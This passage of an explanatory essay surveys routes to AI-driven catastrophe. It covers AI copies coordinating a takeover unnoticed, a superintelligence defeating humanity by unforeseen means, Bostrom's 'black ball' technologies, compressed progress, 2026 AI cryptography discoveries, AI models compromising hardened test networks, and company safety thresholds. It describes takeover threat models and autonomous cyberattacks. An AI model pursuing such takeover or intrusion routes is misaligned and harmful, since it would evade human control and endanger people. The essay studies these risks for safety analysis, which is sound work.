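The argument also depends heavily on the copies acting together without anyone noticing. Copies of one model reason alike, which might help them coordinate without much communication. But this similarity would also help their opponents, who could study one captured copy to predict what the rest would do.

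### Routes that nobody has thought of

By contrast, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect a superintelligent AI to win by means its opponents would not have recognized as possible, as they argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An Aztec soldier who saw a Spanish ship arrive could have guessed that the strangers were dangerous, but not that they had guns. Similarly, anyone can predict that a top chess program will beat an amateur, even if they can't predict any of its moves. On this view, if nobody can describe how an AI would defeat humanity, that is very weak evidence that it could not.

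Karnofsky summarizes an older version of this argument, in which Bostrom imagines an AI with "cognitive superpowers". These include making better plans than people could imagine and inventing weapons that are quick and cheap to build. Karnofsky thinks many readers will find the argument convincing, but he does not think the danger depends on these superpowers.

The two arguments call for different defenses. Banks can look for suspicious payments, companies that sell DNA can screen their orders, and data centers can record which programs they run. These measures help against Karnofsky's AIs, which need money, laboratories and servers. They may do nothing against an attack by an unknown method, because nobody would know what to watch for.

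But the argument that an AI could cause catastrophe by an unknown route is hard to test, and the comparison with chess makes it look stronger than it is. Chess has fixed rules, both players see the whole board, and a program can practise on millions of games. An AI has no such way to practise defeating humanity, and any weapon it invents still has to be built. Claude's 3SUM algorithm shows that experts can overlook a route for decades in a field they know thoroughly, but that algorithm, unlike a weapon, worked as soon as someone wrote it down.

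Yudkowsky and Soares also rely partly on known methods. They expect a real takeover to be stranger, but the AI in their book's fictional takeover mostly uses means a reader would recognize, including stolen money, human helpers and an engineered virus.

### One discovery that makes destruction easy

A new idea could also lead to catastrophe without any AI turning against people, if it put mass destruction within the reach of many. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been gray (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

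Bostrom's main example starts with the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Building a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough. Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them would have spread the secret. Before long, any science student could have worked out how to build a bomb.

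Very few people would want to use such a weapon, but if one person in ten million would destroy a city given an easy way to do it, there are 800 of them among 8 billion. Bostrom calls such people the "apocalyptic residual". The more harm a weapon does, the harder it can be to make and still threaten civilization. If five people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive, but if the same five people could produce a disease that killed billions, civilization would probably last only a few years.

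The hypothesis is that some level of technology makes the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless governments become much better at preventing crime and cooperating with each other. Bostrom defines devastation as at least the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global economic output for over a decade. He considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

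His list also includes dangers that don't come from making destruction easy. A discovery might give a powerful state an incentive to strike first, for example by letting it track an enemy's nuclear submarines. Millions of people might also profit from a technology while each doing a little damage, as with greenhouse gases. That damage comes from widespread use and can build up long after the original idea has become familiar.

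A discovery might also have an effect that its inventors missed. In 1954, American scientists predicted that a test bomb would yield 6 megatons, or 8 at most. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the explosion. An AI that proposes unfamiliar technologies would create more chances for this kind of mistake, even if everyone involved meant well.

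Bostrom's argument does not depend on AI being original, because people may eventually discover a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys civilization, on their own. A fast AI would make the same discoveries sooner. An original AI could also make some that people would not have reached for a long time.

### The same inventions with less time to prepare

Faster technological progress may be dangerous because it leaves people less time to decide how to respond. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, think that AI will probably fit a century of technological progress into a decade. If everything between 1925 and 2025 had happened ten times as fast, they write, the first test of an atomic bomb would have come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would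 have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert later wrote that they would have taken a much riskier course if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours.

Speed is dangerous because some things don't speed up, such as human thought, elections and negotiations. If everything sped up equally, history would take the same path, only faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the mismatch to a century of normal progress in which everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

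Suppose each year of ordinary progress carries a one in 1,000 chance of a catastrophic invention. The chance of at least one over a century is then about 9.5 percent. If the same progress happens in a decade, the total chance is unchanged, but the yearly chance rises to about 1 percent. This agrees with MacAskill and Moorhouse's conclusion that the risk per year would rise significantly for many years. They do not claim that fast progress is worse than slow progress overall.

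The total rises if defences fall behind. Suppose a new weapon would normally arrive 20 years after the first warning, and a defence takes five years to build. If AI makes weapons development ten times faster, the weapon arrives after two years. Even if AI also halves the time needed to build the defence, the defence arrives six months after the weapon. AI may design a better air filter in an afternoon, but people still have to install it in every school and hospital. For this reason, MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to start early on protective equipment, systems for detecting new diseases and lamps that disinfect indoor air.

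Their list of future weapons includes both familiar and new ones. Drone swarms and much larger nuclear arsenals would mostly require more factories. If robots could build factories that built more robots, a country might multiply its nuclear stockpile many times over without a new weapon design. Machines that assemble materials atom by atom would require new discoveries. Faster research makes both kinds more likely, but a treaty can at least name the weapons that already exist.

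### Two kinds of code-breaking

Two events in cryptography in 2026 allow a rough comparison of how governments react when a known method gets faster and when someone finds a new weakness. RSA, a widely used form of encryption, is secure only as long as nobody can split a very large number into the two primes that produced it. The public record for the largest challenge number split this way had stood at 829 bits since 2020.

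The factoring record was broken twice in September 2026. As PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, Eric Lu of Cognition factored an 862-bit number with the company's AI agent, Devin, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic then factored an 896-bit number with Claude. The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on GPUs and ran it on otherwise idle machines.

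This was valuable engineering, but it used an old method, so specialists could estimate what would follow. Weis said that many organizations with large numbers of GPUs could now break 1,024-bit keys. Modern RSA keys usually have at least 2,048 bits. By the standard rough formula for the best published method, factoring a 2,048-bit number takes about 35 billion times as much computing as factoring an 896-bit one. An attacker with a million times the hardware behind the record would still fall short by a factor of about 35,000.

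The other event concerned weaknesses that the public had not known about. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement on December 5 that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found flaws in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods, so outsiders can't tell how original the ideas are or how much of the work the models did.

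These findings caused far more official concern. In a joint statement on December 2, published by the National Security Agency (NSA), three US agencies called for faster upgrades but said the advances were not an "immediate and widespread threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that on the same day the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. A cryptography researcher quoted in Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* called such a warning "quite rare".

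The NSA had already privately asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop this research and leave any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). On December 6, VandeHei (2026) wrote in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that it was unclear whether every company had complied. A day later, Faisal (2026) cited a Reuters report in *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* that Anthropic had been holding off since October and that Google had almost stopped in November. OpenAI had also paused.

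Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) reports that the NSA is considering going further, with sweeping restrictions. According to Faisal, these include requiring security clearances for people who do sensitive code-breaking work with AI and giving the agency a first look at any significant findings.

The three agencies' reason has more to do with originality than with speed. They noted that the latest models can solve mathematical problems nobody had solved before, which has "real implications" for cryptography. Defenders can predict how much more computing power will help an attacker and choose longer keys in advance, but a new idea can make attacks easier by an amount nobody can predict.

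Speed and copies still matter once there is an idea. VandeHei reports that the companies have not cracked encryption but told officials that they plausibly could with enough computing power. A written method is much easier to steal than a data center, and he also reports that intelligence officials fear China might steal the work.

The comparison is imperfect because the two events differ in more than originality. The undisclosed weaknesses may affect more important systems than the factoring record does, which would explain the reaction just as well. No one had shown that the danger was immediate, either. Experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*). UK officials confirmed the undisclosed discovery but saw "no immediate threat", according to a report quoted in *NSA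 Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026).

The officials also face a mild version of Szilard's dilemma. They want organizations to replace their encryption quickly, but explaining exactly why could help attackers. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) complains that the people who know the details are reportedly sworn to secrecy, so everyone else has to rely on hints. Tsai quotes one such hint from Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who advised people to assume the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves, another common basis for encryption. Banks can act on that advice, but attackers can also use it to decide where to look.

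Secrecy will probably help only for a while, since two companies found weaknesses independently and others may do the same. A replacement already exists in the US government's post-quantum standards, which Anthropic says the findings do not affect. Both companies now plan to switch their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. If the rest of the world switches in time, the discovery is what Bostrom calls a gray ball. But switching cannot protect messages that spies have already copied, and the NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted data to read later.

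### Original security research for $168

Attackers do not have to break encryption if they can get into the computers at either end. This usually means combining known techniques with a previously unknown flaw in the target's software, which takes both persistence and a little originality.

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over a small, weakly defended network that the UK AI Security Institute had built as a test. The institute estimates that the attack's 32 steps would take a person 20 hours. The model completed all 32 in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt. A test like this mainly measures whether an AI can complete a long chain of dependent steps.

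In December, the institute reported on a much harder test in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. The range was a hardened simulation of a company network, and its designers had not deliberately left a way in. OpenAI's two Astra models compromised it without human help in every run they completed, and both did original security research along the way. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

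The conditions favored the attacker. The models ran with their safeguards off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. A real company might notice an intruder and cut it off. The result shows that the models can find a way through a hardened system when nobody interferes, but not how often they would succeed against a defended one.

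Other testing suggests that the improvement is real but has limits. The security company Irregular tests whether models can find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent of the easy challenges, compared with 14 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39 percent of the hard ones, compared with 17 percent. Neither model solved any challenge in the top tier.

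Finding an unknown flaw of a familiar type takes much less originality than inventing a new kind of attack, but the low price matters more. At $168 a run, an attacker with $100,000 could make almost 600 attempts, each against a different target. Once a model can do modestly original work cheaply, an attacker can cause harm on a large scale by running many copies in parallel.

### What companies' safety thresholds measure

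AI companies publish frameworks that list which model capabilities require added safeguards. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model has "High" capability if it could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and "Critical" capability if it could open unprecedented new ones. The table compares that version with the 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

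| Company | Known biological or chemical dangers | New dangers of the same kind | Speed of AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Helps a novice create a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat | A new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
| Anthropic | Significantly helps people with basic technical training | Substantially helps a moderately well-funded state program, for example with new weapon designs | Two years of average 2018–2024 progress in one year |
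| Google DeepMind | Helps groups with low to medium resources enough to add severe harm | No separate threshold | Progress substantially faster than in the past |

OpenAI treats new dangers as more serious. A model with High capability needs safeguards before release, while one with Critical capability also needs them during development, even if the company never releases it. This makes sense if a new method might leak or cause harm before anyone outside the company has a defence. But this policy judgment does not prove that new methods will kill more people than old ones.

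Anthropic's higher threshold covers both originality and speed. A model can reach it by helping a state program design new weapons, or by greatly speeding up what the program already does. Google DeepMind considers only how much harm the model's help would add, so a familiar method that does enough damage counts as much as a new one.

OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks covers a model that can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or carry out "novel strategies" against hardened targets given only a general goal. The first criterion depends partly on how many systems the model can break into, and the second depends more directly on originality. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out the Critical level, and the UK institute considers its December result evidence for that rating.

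OpenAI's rule for AI research also has two alternative conditions. A model is Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if AI research becomes five times as fast. The second condition does not require any original ideas from the AI, and its fivefold speed-up is smaller than the initial eightfold speed-up in Davidson and Houlden's median forecast.

Most of these thresholds depend on what a model can do, not on how many copies of it are running. If a company went from running a thousand copies of a High model to running a million, as in Karnofsky's scenario, it would cross another of OpenAI's thresholds only if the extra copies sped up AI research fivefold.
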